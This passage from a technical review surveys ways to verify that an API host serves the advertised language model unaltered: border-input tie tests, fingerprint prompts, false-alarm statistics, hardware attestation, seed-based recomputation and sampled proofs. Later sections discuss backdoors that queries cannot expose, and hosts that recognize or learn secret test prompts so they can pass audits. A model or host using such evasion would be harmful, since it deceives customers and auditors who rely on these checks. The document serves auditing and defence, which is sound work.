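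Chauvin and colleagues attribute the many ties they found between logits to rounding and to small variations between runs. Exact real numbers would almost never tie, but in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range often round to the same value. Rounding alone probably doesn't produce a border input at temperature zero, because software usually resolves the same tie the same way each time. Variation between runs more likely decides which token comes out ahead. If so, a change to the model has to move the logits by more than this variation to make the same token win every time.

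### Finding border inputs by asking

The search needs no weights. The customer sends random prompts of one token, three times each at the lowest temperature the host allows, and keeps those that produce more than one first token. Suppose a share $f$ of all prompts are border inputs with two equally likely tokens, and the customer moves on as soon as two answers differ. Finding one border input then takes on average

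$$\frac4f-\frac23$$

requests. If $f$ is 1%, that is 399 requests, compared with 400 when the customer tries each prompt twice and about 456 with four tries. The choice between two and three tries hardly matters. Among the nine open models on which Chauvin and colleagues tested the method, between 0.5% and 6% of 20,000 prompts were border inputs. On commercial endpoints, the whole preparation cost about half a cent per endpoint.

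A border input found on one endpoint is of little use on another. If a prompt is a border input for one model, its odds of being one for a different model are only 1.07 times those of other prompts. For the same model at another provider, they are 2.4 times as high. That is still a fairly weak link for what should be the same weights, which fits the idea that the serving system partly determines where ties appear. In one search, Chauvin and colleagues found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API, but none in almost 15,000 requests to the same model on Amazon Bedrock.

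*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that the customer may also have to search for prompts again after every detected change. The paper's monitor avoids this by using the same ordinary prompts for every endpoint, but it needs 800 short requests per check. In controlled tests, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

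### Comparing which tokens appear

At very low temperature, the model should answer a border input with each of the tied tokens equally often and with no other token. Chauvin and colleagues' basic test therefore checks only which tokens appear, not how often, and reports a change if any token appears in one period and not in the other.

Suppose $k$ tokens tie, and the customer takes $n_1$ samples at the start and $n_2$ later. If the model is unchanged, a false alarm can occur only when one of the batches happens to miss a token, which gives

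$$\Pr[\text{false alarm}]\le k\Bigl(1-\frac1k\Bigr)^{n_1}+k\Bigl(1-\frac1k\Bigr)^{n_2}$$

If the model has changed, so that $k_1$ tokens were possible before, $k_2$ are possible now and $c$ are common to both, the test stays silent only if every sample is one of the common tokens:

$$\Pr[\text{miss}]\le\Bigl(\frac{c}{k_1}\Bigr)^{n_1}\Bigl(\frac{c}{k_2}\Bigr)^{n_2}$$

The most common case in their experiments is a tie between two tokens that collapses to one of them. With 50 samples at the start, the chance of missing a complete collapse is at most $2^{-50}$. False alarms are much more likely. If the tie has not changed and the test takes three later samples, all three are the same token a quarter of the time, which triggers a false alarm. With ten later samples, the false alarm rate falls to 0.2%.

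Comparing sets also loses much of the sensitivity that the theory predicts. In the example with a shift of 0.01 at temperature 0.01, the two tied tokens end up with probabilities of 73% and 27%. Ten samples will usually still contain both tokens, so the test reports a change only about 4% of the time. The test works well when the tie breaks completely, which is what Chauvin and colleagues mostly saw at temperature zero.

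The experiments instead use a graded score and spread the samples over five prompts, with three later samples for each. The score is the average across prompts of the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the token frequencies in the starting batch and in the later samples. If the starting batch was split evenly between two tokens, three identical later answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. An unchanged model gives three identical answers on all five prompts in about one in 1,000 checks, and on at least four of them in 1.6% of checks. Averaging therefore reduces the false alarm rate from 25% to a tolerable level with only 15 requests, although a customer who checked every hour and raised an alarm only when all five prompts gave identical answers would still see about nine false alarms a year.

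### Results on altered models

Chauvin and colleagues tested this version on nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using an extended TinyChange with up to 4,096 fine-tuning steps and even fainter pruning and noise. The area under the ROC curve was 0.90, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The next-best method that needs only text, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Log probability tracking remained slightly better than border inputs, at nearly the same price per request, since both methods send about one token and receive one.

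For models with a single step of fine-tuning, the area under the ROC curve was 0.87. This is remarkably high for a test that uses only 15 words, and it suggests that even a very slight update breaks many ties. At a strict threshold, however, the check may detect far fewer than 87% of such updates, because the area averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, including many that are too high for an hourly check.

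### Results on live services

Chauvin and colleagues then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts per endpoint, and on 76% with 2,000. The figure rose to 78% when they included models that write out their reasoning before answering, for which they used the first word of the reasoning. They found at least five border inputs, the number used in the benchmark, on 66% to 69% of the endpoints.

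In a separate, earlier study, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change as lasting if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints had such a change. Together AI's changelog explains one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a larger model. Two other changes, both to endpoints for DeepSeek-V3-0324, may reflect a similar redirection, but the only evidence is that Together AI announced one for that model on January 23.

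Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability study. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different criteria, so the higher rate may not mean that providers had become less stable. The threshold of 0.5 is rather strict. If two tokens originally appeared 70% and 30% of the time and only the more common one remains, the distance is only 0.3, so the study could have missed changes of the kind the method is meant to detect. The one confirmed case was a swap of the whole model, which much cruder tests would have detected. Evidence that border inputs can reveal a single fine-tuning step still comes only from models that the researchers altered themselves.

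Some endpoints cannot be tested this way. The customer must be able to set the temperature and see the first token the model produces. Two endpoints that served OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Amazon Bedrock hid the reasoning, which begins with that token. The first visible token came after a long sampled text that differed from one request to the next, so the customer could not observe a tie at the start of the reasoning.

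The sample also favoured cheap endpoints, because Chauvin and colleagues started from the two cheapest endpoints for each model and each provider and dropped any that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. The checks cost a few dollars a year, so price is no great obstacle to monitoring more expensive models. But the share of those models with usable border inputs could be quite different from 73%, especially if more of them reason before answering and hide the reasoning.

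A customer can detect only changes made after they start monitoring the service. An auditor could fix this by running the search when the model is approved, through an API that the developer vouches for. The auditor would have to ensure that the public service runs on the same hardware and software, since border inputs seem to depend on those too.

### Recognizing a model from one-word answers

Several groups published methods in 2026 for the coarser task of telling whether a reseller serves the advertised model or a different one. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asks models for things like a random number between 1 and 100. Language models are bad at choosing randomly. For example, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly said 47, and GPT-4o spread its answers over several numbers. Bruckner collected such answers from 165 models, with ten tasks in each of four languages,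 for $34.44 in total.

To check an endpoint, the customer compares its answers with those of a trusted deployment of the same model. With the threshold set so that the test wrongly rejects genuine models as often as it wrongly accepts others, both error rates were 7.3%. They were 10.6% when the test used only 8 of the 40 combinations of task and language, or about 120 requests. Writer's endpoint for Palmyra X5, which the company sells as its own model, stood out because its answers were as close to those of an open Qwen model as two batches from a single model typically are to each other. Bruckner treats this as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

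Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, turn a similar idea into a formal test with a chosen false alarm rate of 5%. Each audit uses five multiple-choice questions and 250 requests, and costs between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models they priced. They report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, including versions from the same family. Fang and colleagues instead ask about obscure facts, and keep the questions that the genuine model repeatedly answers the same way, even if the answer is wrong. Their test detected all 155 swaps that would profit a dishonest reseller and raised no alarm on 16 unchanged models.

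These tests look for answers that differ between models but stay stable within one, whereas a border input is useful because its answer is unstable. If a model picks one number 95% of the time, that number will usually remain its most common answer after a little fine-tuning, for the same reason that a classifier's label is less likely to change when its margin is wide. A customer might use a one-word test at the start to confirm that the endpoint serves roughly the right model, then use border inputs to detect later changes. A quantized or lightly fine-tuned copy that was in place from the beginning could still pass both checks.

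## Why can an unchanged language model fail the check?

The guarantee of no false alarms that He and colleagues gave in 2019 depends on an unchanged model always returning the same output for the same input. Random sampling breaks this assumption for language models. In practice, the answers still vary when the temperature is set to zero, even though the model then always picks the most likely token.

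### Sums that depend on how busy the server is

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 both times and gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Every logit of a language model comes from a long chain of such sums.

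*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, attributes the variation in an unchanged model's output to changes in batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. In a large batch, each core of the graphics card can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds the partial results. This changes the order of addition, which can change the result. Customers can't see or control how many other people are using the service, so the variation looks random to them. People often blame the cores for working in parallel and finishing in an unpredictable order, but a graphics card that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns exactly the same result each time.

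The article reports a test of the effect on Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two runs would produce the same full text at most about 8% of the time. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the model states Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

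Rounding therefore changes the answer only where two tokens nearly tie. A checker who reads only the first token of an ordinary prompt may never see a change. But a checker who expects "Queens" as the 103rd token would see a different token in 0.8% of queries, or about 70 times a year with hourly checks. The 2019 guarantee could fail for the same reason on an image very close to a decision boundary.

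A host can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines wrote routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. An 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics card took between 42 and 55 seconds to handle 1,000 requests with these routines, compared with 26 seconds normally. The researchers had put little effort into speed, so the slowdown may be smaller by now. But results can still differ between hardware or software versions, and a large service may send successive requests to different machines.

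### Settings that differ from the recording

Other false alarms occur because the host samples tokens in a way the owner did not expect. Bai and colleagues tested ESF with its list of 50 admissible first tokens and found no false alarms when the host sampled from 50 tokens or fewer. When the host sampled from up to 100, one prompt gave a false alarm in 11.2% of tests.

The reported false-alarm rate drops to 2.8% with five prompts, which doesn't fit the paper's stated rule. Under that rule, an alarm on any of the five prompts counts, and one of the five is picked at random from the same pool as the single prompt. Five prompts should therefore raise false alarms at least as often as one, and about 45% of the time if the prompts were independent. An owner who follows the stated rule should plan for a false-alarm rate of at least 11%.

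Recording 100 tokens instead of 50 would prevent these alarms, but a tampered model would then pass whenever it output one of the 50 extra tokens. The host's settings also affect how often the check detects real tampering. One prompt detected a backdoor in the last three layers in 98.2% of tests when the host sampled from at most 10 tokens, and in 47.8% when it sampled from at most 100. Narrow sampling probably helps because the altered model's most likely tokens were often outside the recorded set.

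RESF can allow for a lower temperature than the recorded one, but a higher temperature makes rare tokens more common. Suppose an unrecorded token is 0.0001 times as likely as the top token at temperature 0.7. At temperature 1, the ratio becomes

$$0.0001^{\,0.7/1}\approx0.0016$$

The token is now 16 times as likely relative to the top one. If the top token has almost all the probability, the unrecorded token will appear at least once in 100 queries about 15% of the time. Hu and colleagues, who recorded their prompts at temperature 0.7, measured a much smaller increase in false alarms, from 1.53% at that temperature to 2.12% at 1.0, so on most prompts the unrecorded tokens must have been much rarer than in this example. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduced false alarms to 0.03% but also reduced the detection rate.

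### A family of honest configurations

Besides choosing the temperature, an honest host may add a system prompt, discourage repetition, store the weights at lower precision or change its serving software. *API-TAIL* cites experiments in which changing only the serving software changed a model's output, even with the same weights and sampling settings. An unchanged model can therefore have many output distributions, and a check that compares the service with only one of them may flag an honest host.

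*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with coding agents, services in which a language model reads, edits and runs code. It listed nine legitimate configurations of Qwen3.5-27B, which differed in reasoning mode, system prompt, added project notes and numerical precision. Each of six existing tests wrongly flagged the model in at least one configuration. Three of them, including Model Equality Testing, did so in every audit when the host had switched reasoning off.

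Their own measurements did no better when they compared them with the default configuration alone, flagging 68.6% of honest audits. They therefore test every authorized configuration separately. For each configuration $g$ they compute a p-value $p_g$, the probability of seeing a mismatch at least this large if the host were running the approved model in that configuration. They reject the host's claim only if

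$$\max_g\,p_g\le\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted false alarm rate. If the host is honest and uses configuration $g^*$, the condition can hold only when $p_{g^*}\le\alpha$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. The guarantee holds however many configurations are on the list, but not if the host uses one that is missing from it. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the rate of false alarms on the same audits fell from 68.6% to 1.4%.

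Collecting more data can increase false alarms in a test with a single reference. When Lu and colleagues quadrupled the number of coding tasks, the average false alarm rate of such a test rose from 23.7% to 37.0%. The honest configurations differ from the reference, and a larger sample makes the difference easier to detect.

Allowing a tolerance around the default configuration doesn't work either, because three honest configurations differed more from the default than three altered models did. The altered models included a 4-bit version and one with its tendency to refuse requests removed. A tolerance wide enough for all the honest configurations let all three altered models pass. CertClaim separates the honest configurations from these altered models by combining several kinds of evidence, such as how the agent works through a task and how it answers unrelated test questions, and requiring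 one configuration to fit all of it. This still fails for some small changes. When the researchers blended the model Devstral with its predecessor, giving the predecessor a weight of 25% or less, the agent's behaviour changed less than it did under authorized configuration changes.

*API-TAIL* handles part of the family by fitting a temperature, much as RESF does, and the rest with a list. It is for customers who can run the advertised model themselves, and it looks for hosts that send some requests to a cheaper model. For each token $t$ of an answer, the customer computes the surprisal $s_t$, which is minus the log probability under the advertised model, along with its expected value $H_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. The answer's score is

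$$z=\frac{\sum_t(s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$

The customer chooses the temperature that brings the sum of all the answers' scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. A legitimate change of settings tends to shift every answer a little, and the fitted temperature removes most of that shift. If the answers come from another model, individual ones tend to stand out even after the temperature is fitted.

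The alarm threshold is the highest that any of 16 to 19 simulated honest configurations requires. In the experiments, it was between 5 and 8 unusual answers out of 200. On 26 real endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. This result depended on a complete list of configurations: when the list left out the settings that discourage repetition, the false alarm rate on the model developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5% to 26.9%.

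A long list makes the check less sensitive. When the researchers calibrated Model Equality Testing on the same configurations, it never detected a host that replaced 10% of its short answers, while API-TAIL detected this in 33% of audits for one model and 89% for another. The list also determines what counts as tampering. It includes weights at 4-bit precision, so this version of the check is designed to accept a change that sensitive samples were meant to detect.

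Miao and colleagues compare the service with a single trusted endpoint and claim only to test whether the two behave alike. They measured how often the unchanged model passed under 26 altered configurations, using four models and 100 audits for each combination. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a lower limit on answer length. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time after moderate changes, such as a request for answers in lower case. GPT-6 Sol never passed after the larger changes tested on it, while Claude and DeepSeek always passed after some of them. The effect of a new setting is therefore hard to predict without testing it on the same model.

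### A year of hourly checks

A customer who checks every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an unchanged model would cause about

$$8{,}760\times0.01\approx88$$

false alarms a year. At the 5% level that CertClaim and Miao and colleagues use for a single audit, there would be up to 438. To expect only one a year, the customer needs a rate of about 0.011% per check.

A stricter threshold makes real changes slower to detect. Suppose the check produces a score that varies normally from hour to hour, and that tampering raises its average by either three standard deviations (a large change) or one (a small change). The customer can raise the threshold, or keep the 1% threshold and wait for two alarms in a row:

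| Rule | False alarms per year | Average wait, large change | Average wait, small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm at 1% | 88 | 1.3 hours | 11 hours |
| One alarm at 0.011% | 1 | 4 hours | 11.5 days |
| Two alarms in a row at 1% | 0.9 | 3 hours | 5 days |

The stricter rules delay detection of a large, lasting change by only a few hours. Small changes take days to detect, and short ones may go undetected. If a host swaps the model for a single hour, the two-alarm rule never detects it. The 0.011% threshold detects a large change in that hour about 25% of the time, compared with 75% for the 1% threshold. Taking about twice as many samples per check would raise the stricter threshold's detection rate to 75%.

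These figures assume that harmless variation in one hour is independent of variation in the next. But new serving software or a different type of graphics card may stay in place for weeks, and would then trigger repeated alarms. Waiting for a second alarm therefore filters out brief fluctuations but not lasting configuration changes.

The strict rule that Chauvin and colleagues used to monitor log probabilities also made real changes slower to detect and easier to miss. Their hourly checks covered 42.8 endpoint-years, so a 1% false alarm rate would have produced about 3,750 false alarms, a hundred times the 37 changes they reported. They compared each block of 24 hourly samples with the block before it, and the minimum difference they reported was 1. Ignoring random variation, a sudden shift of 2 would take about 12 hours to reach that minimum, because only then would it affect half of the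 later block. If the same shift lasted only six hours, the measured difference would peak at 0.5 and the monitor would not report it. The four-day rule in the study of border inputs delays every report by at least four days.

### More sensitive queries also pick up more noise

The owner faces a similar choice when selecting prompts. Suppose the top token leads its rival by a margin $m$, and harmless variation moves this lead up and down with a standard deviation of 0.01. Tampering reduces the lead by 0.03. The table shows how often the top token changes on a single query at temperature zero:

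| Margin of the prompt | Unchanged model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 16% | 98% |
| 0.02 | 2.3% | 84% |
| 0.03 | 0.13% | 50% |
| 0.04 | 0.003% | 16% |

A narrower margin detects more tampering but also raises more false alarms from rounding differences. At a margin of 0.03, the check misses half of the tampered models and would still raise about 12 false alarms a year if it ran hourly. Repeating the query helps only if the rounding differences change from one request to the next.

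The owner can improve both columns only by finding prompts on which tampering changes the lead more, relative to the harmless variation. A prompt that is more sensitive to the weights doesn't necessarily do this, because it probably also amplifies small rounding errors in the same layers. RESF's entropy penalty reduces only the variation that comes from random sampling. The owner would have to measure the rest by running the unchanged model under different loads, on different machines and with each approved configuration, and then discard the prompts whose answers vary most.

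## What can a passed check not rule out?

When a model gives the recorded answers to all five prompts, most of the kinds of tampering that researchers have tested are unlikely, but some changes could still go unnoticed.

### Five prompts against 8 billion weights

Take a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, and suppose that the host returns the logits of all 128,256 tokens for the first position, which is far more than real services do. Five prompts then yield

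$$5\times128{,}256=641{,}280$$

numbers, each with its own gradient. As with image classifiers, a small change perpendicular to all of these gradients leaves the outputs the same to first order, and more than 99.99% of the independent directions have this property.

The count is even less favourable for changes before the last layer. The model computes all its logits from the 4,096 entries of the list $a$ that enters the last layer, so five prompts supply at most 20,480 independent numbers about the other layers. Covering the roughly 7.5 billion weights in those layers would take at least 1.8 million prompts. Cai and colleagues point out that an auditor with complete logits could reconstruct the space they span and watch it for changes, but that no well-known provider returns complete logits. A customer who gets only text sees one token per query, which carries at most 17 bits of information.

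Despite these numbers, a random change almost never lies entirely in the undetected directions. On average, about 0.9% of its length falls within the space that the 641,280 gradients span. This small part may be enough to alter an answer, because the owner has picked prompts with long gradients or narrow margins. Fine-tuning and quantization are not random, but neither steers the weights away from the gradients of prompts that the host has never seen. This fits the results for ESF and RESF, where five prompts detected at least 96% of the changes of every kind tested.

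An attacker who wanted to change the network only in directions the check can't detect would first have to know which prompts the owner uses. Keeping the prompts secret therefore protects the check in a way that adding more queries can't, though a file hash doesn't need this secrecy.

### Changes that appear on almost no input

If a backdoor changes the model's answer to one ordinary prompt in a million, a checker who sends ordinary prompts at random needs about 3 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing the change. Sensitive prompts need far fewer because most backdoors also disturb the model slightly on inputs without the trigger. The backdoor experiments on image classifiers and language models all rely on this side effect, but a backdoor need not have it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic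 assumptions that, for certain backdoored classifiers, finding even one input on which they differ from the original is infeasible without the attacker's key, so no efficient test that only sends queries can expose them.

A better search for test inputs would not get around this theorem. The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible, but not that they are common. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) concludes that the usual way of installing a backdoor in a language model can't produce one with this kind of protection when the backdoor enters the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples.

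Let $V$ be the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The attacker labels examples according to $V$ and trains the model on them until it misbehaves on triggers and behaves normally otherwise. This training is a way to learn $V$ from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat it and obtain a predictor of triggers that is about as accurate as the attacker's own backdoor. If $V$ is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

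This helps a remote customer less than it helps an owner or auditor, because the proof assumes a defender who has the weights and a representative set of labelled triggers, and customers usually have neither. The proof covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists, and it excludes backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights. An owner who can read the deployed file has the much simpler option of checking its hash, which changes if a backdoor is added after approval, however rarely the backdoor acts.

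### A host that recognizes the test

Test prompts, like sensitive images, should look ordinary, so that the host answers them with the model it really serves. The prompts that ESF and RESF produce don't yet look ordinary. A common measure is perplexity, which reflects how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 22 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 22 equally likely ones. Hu and colleagues report an average perplexity of 5,729 for RESF's prompts and 22 for ordinary text of the same length. For ESF, Bai and colleagues report about 5.6 million, compared with 20 for ordinary text. That is far above the perplexity of about 152,000 that a model would have if it gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

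Prompts that read more like ordinary text are less sensitive to tampering. When Bai and colleagues kept each prompt close in meaning to the ordinary text it started from, perplexity fell to 66, but one prompt detected tampering in only 27.6% of tests and five prompts together in 93.4%. Without this constraint, the lowest detection rates in their main experiments were 43.4% for one prompt and 99.2% for five. An owner could compensate by using more prompts. If separate sets of five failed independently, two sets would together miss about 0.4% of changes.

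Both groups also tried spreading the optimized tokens through 100 tokens of ordinary text, which lowered perplexity to 43 for ESF and 32 for RESF. Bai and colleagues describe the detection rates as comparably high, and Hu and colleagues say the prompts remain robust, but neither gives a figure with the claim. Perplexity is only one measure of how ordinary a prompt looks. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) proved that the more sensitive test queries are to tampering, compared with ordinary queries, the easier it is to tell the two apart. Sensitivity alone therefore doesn't make a check efficient against a host that adapts.

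The owner also has to keep the individual prompts secret. Bai and colleagues split their pool of prompts in half and assumed that an attacker had obtained one half. The detection rate with a single leaked prompt eventually fell to 0%, but prompts from the other half lost only a little of their sensitivity, so the method can still work with prompts that have not leaked.

A host sees every prompt it answers, so reusing a prompt is somewhat risky even without a leak. Wang and colleagues therefore want a large pool of queries that each user uses only once, within a limited time. This is easy with their image method, which makes a query in about a second. An hourly check with five fresh ESF prompts would use 43,800 prompts a year. At 299 seconds each for Llama-3-8B, making them would take two graphics cards about five months. Making enough for a year of daily checks would take about six days,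 which seems practical for an owner.

Many of the changes that customers care about involve no attempt to hide anything. A host can't hide a fault it doesn't know about, such as the bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025, and it isn't trying to hide an update it forgot to announce. Bai and colleagues add that cloud platforms mostly screen for harmful or private outputs, not for odd inputs. A pass is therefore good evidence against mistakes, but much weaker evidence against deliberate changes by a host that watches for tests.

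### Who keeps the record?

A check only compares the deployed model's answers with the recorded ones, so it cannot detect a change made before the recording. An auditor should therefore record the answers from the same copy of the model that it evaluates, ideally on the same day.

Who holds the queries also matters. Wang and colleagues argue against leaving verification to the host, which could supply expected answers that match an altered model. In their design, the developer sends the approved model to an independent server, which makes and stores the queries. Customers pay for a small set, about seven in the experiments, send them to the host and compare the answers with the server's record. ESF and RESF also assume a trusted third party that stores and distributes the prompts.

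This arrangement moves the trust to the third party, which could deliberately or carelessly pass the prompts to the host or replace the recorded answers with those of another model. Replaced answers are the easier problem to solve. At approval, the owner can publish a digest of each prompt, its recorded answers and a long random string. The random string prevents anyone from finding the prompt by hashing guesses. A customer who later receives the prompt, the answers and the string can recompute the digest and detect any change to the record.

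A published digest doesn't stop a custodian from leaking prompts. The owner can limit the damage by splitting the pool between two custodians who don't share their halves. The leak experiment suggests that if one half leaked, the other would remain useful. The owner could also keep a reserve that no custodian has seen. None of this helps if the owner is the one under suspicion. A regulator who doubts a developer's record would need someone else to make the queries, using a copy of the weights that the regulator has reason to trust.

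### Attesting the loaded weights

Stronger evidence requires more from the host than answers to queries. Trusted hardware can link a hash of the weights to the model that produced an answer. Cai and colleagues describe how to build such a service:

1. The host starts a virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor whose memory the host's other software can't read or alter. A graphics card with the same protection connects to it over a secure channel.
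2. As the machine starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system and its start-up settings.
3. A start-up program, which that hash covers, verifies the rest of the disk, including the software that will run the model.
4. The model-serving software hashes the weights and confirms that the model's name always goes with the same hash.
5. The software creates a key pair for encrypted connections and keeps the private key inside the protected machine.
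6. The processor signs a report of its measurements. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurements with those expected from the published software, and confirms that the connection uses the protected machine's key.

The serving software has to be public, because otherwise nobody could tell what the measured program does. The weights can stay private, but then customers can only confirm that the hash of the weights hasn't changed, unless an auditor recorded that hash when evaluating the model. If the weights are public, anyone can compute the correct hash.

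Attestation deals with several of the problems above. It works regardless of how many weights changed or how rarely the change affects an answer. It also uses no special test query that could be recognized, because the evidence applies to the whole connection. Each customer still has to check their own connection, since a report about one machine proves nothing about another.

As Cai and colleagues acknowledge, the customer now has to trust the maker of the hardware instead of the host. The customer must believe that the hardware's design has no exploitable flaw and that nobody has stolen the maker's signing keys. The customer also relies on somebody having examined the public software closely enough to find any hidden way around the hash check.

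Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one Nvidia H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or 2.9%. With a single request, it fell by 15%. The first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) cite a higher estimate of about 20% for the same type of card. They also object that only certain Nvidia hardware supports this protection, so hosts that run models on other chips, such as Google's or Amazon's, would have to redesign much of their infrastructure.

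### Recomputing answers with a shared seed

A customer who has the weights can check the host's ordinary answers instead of sending special prompts. The main difficulty is that the host samples its answers at random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this randomness by having the customer and the host use the same random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices.

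Their method, Token-DiFR, works with a common way of sampling. The software draws a random number $g_i$ for each token from the seed, and outputs the token with the highest value of

$$z_i+T\,g_i$$

where $z_i$ is the logit and $T$ the temperature. Anyone with the same logits and the same seed gets the same token. The verifier runs the reference model once over the prompt and the finished answer, computes these values at every position, and measures how far the host's token falls short of the highest one.

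Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.1, 1.3 and 0.4. The values are 2.1, 2.3 and 0.4, so an honest host outputs the second token. The gap would be 0.2 if the host returned the first token and 1.9 if it returned the third. Rounding differences on an honest host rarely change the token, and when they do, the gap is usually tiny. The verifier caps very large gaps and averages over many tokens.

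In experiments with three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched when the host was honest. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit quantized models from unaltered ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With small changes like this, more than 95% of tokens often stayed the same, so the evidence has to come from many answers.

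The method still requires deciding which configurations count as honest. For the 30-billion-parameter model, one widely used software library produced gaps about as large as those from 8-bit storage, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest configurations. When the verifier used the same setup as the host, the basic score could detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 from a few thousand tokens. It could not do so reliably when the main set included several types of graphics card.

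Unlike sensitive prompts, this method lets customers check answers from their normal work and choose which ones after receiving them, so the host can't prepare for the test. The check adds no work for the host, and the verifier can process a finished answer three to five times faster than the host can generate one. But the verifier needs the weights, the seed and the exact sampling procedure, so customers of a closed model can't use this method. Checks at temperature zero don't need the seed, but they don't cover requests at other temperatures.

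Recomputation provides evidence about the answers checked, not directly about the weights. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in those answers, the host may pass the check. The experiments covered quantization, wrong sampling settings and simulated bugs, but not fine-tuning or backdoors, so they don't show how many tokens it would take to detect a small adapter.

### Proving a sample of the computations

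A verifier without the weights can ask the host for a proof. Verifiable computation lets the host show that it ran a particular calculation correctly without revealing private inputs such as the weights. Its strongest form, the zero-knowledge proof, relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware but is extremely slow for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 13 minutes to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take around 18 days.

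*IMMACULATE* reduces the proving work by requiring proofs for only a small sample of answers. The host first publishes a commitment to the full-precision model, a digest that binds it to those weights without revealing them. For every request, it also records the logits behind each token and sends a commitment to them with the answer. The auditor sends ordinary requests and identifies itself only after receiving the answers. The host must then prove how far the recorded logits were from those of the committed model.

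Rounding rarely causes large differences when the host runs the model as advertised. On a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, the total variation distance between the two sets of token probabilities exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens when the host used the advertised 16-bit numbers, 1.7% when it used 8-bit numbers, and 11% when it ran a much smaller model. The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed the 0.1 threshold.

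A single answer often isn't enough to expose quantization. At the strict threshold that Guo and colleagues chose, one audited answer revealed it between 1.3% and 10.3% of the time. Sampling makes up for this. If a host cheats on 10% of requests and an audit catches 1% of the dishonest answers, the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of at least one detection is

$$\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-0.1\times0.01)}\approx3{,}000$$

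To avoid accusing honest hosts, the auditor tolerates up to three flagged answers among 3,000 a day. The dishonest host in this example would have about a 35% chance of failing on any one day, and about two chances in a million of passing every day for a month. This rule is based on a false alarm rate of under one in 100,000 answers, which was extrapolated statistically because the experiments included only thousands of honest answers.

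Recording the logits reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference, so 3,000 proofs take as long as serving 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary requests. That is negligible for a service with a billion requests a day but not for one with a million. The prototype produced its proofs inside a protected area of an ordinary processor, which avoids special graphics cards. Customers would still have to trust a hardware maker until purely mathematical proofs become fast enough.

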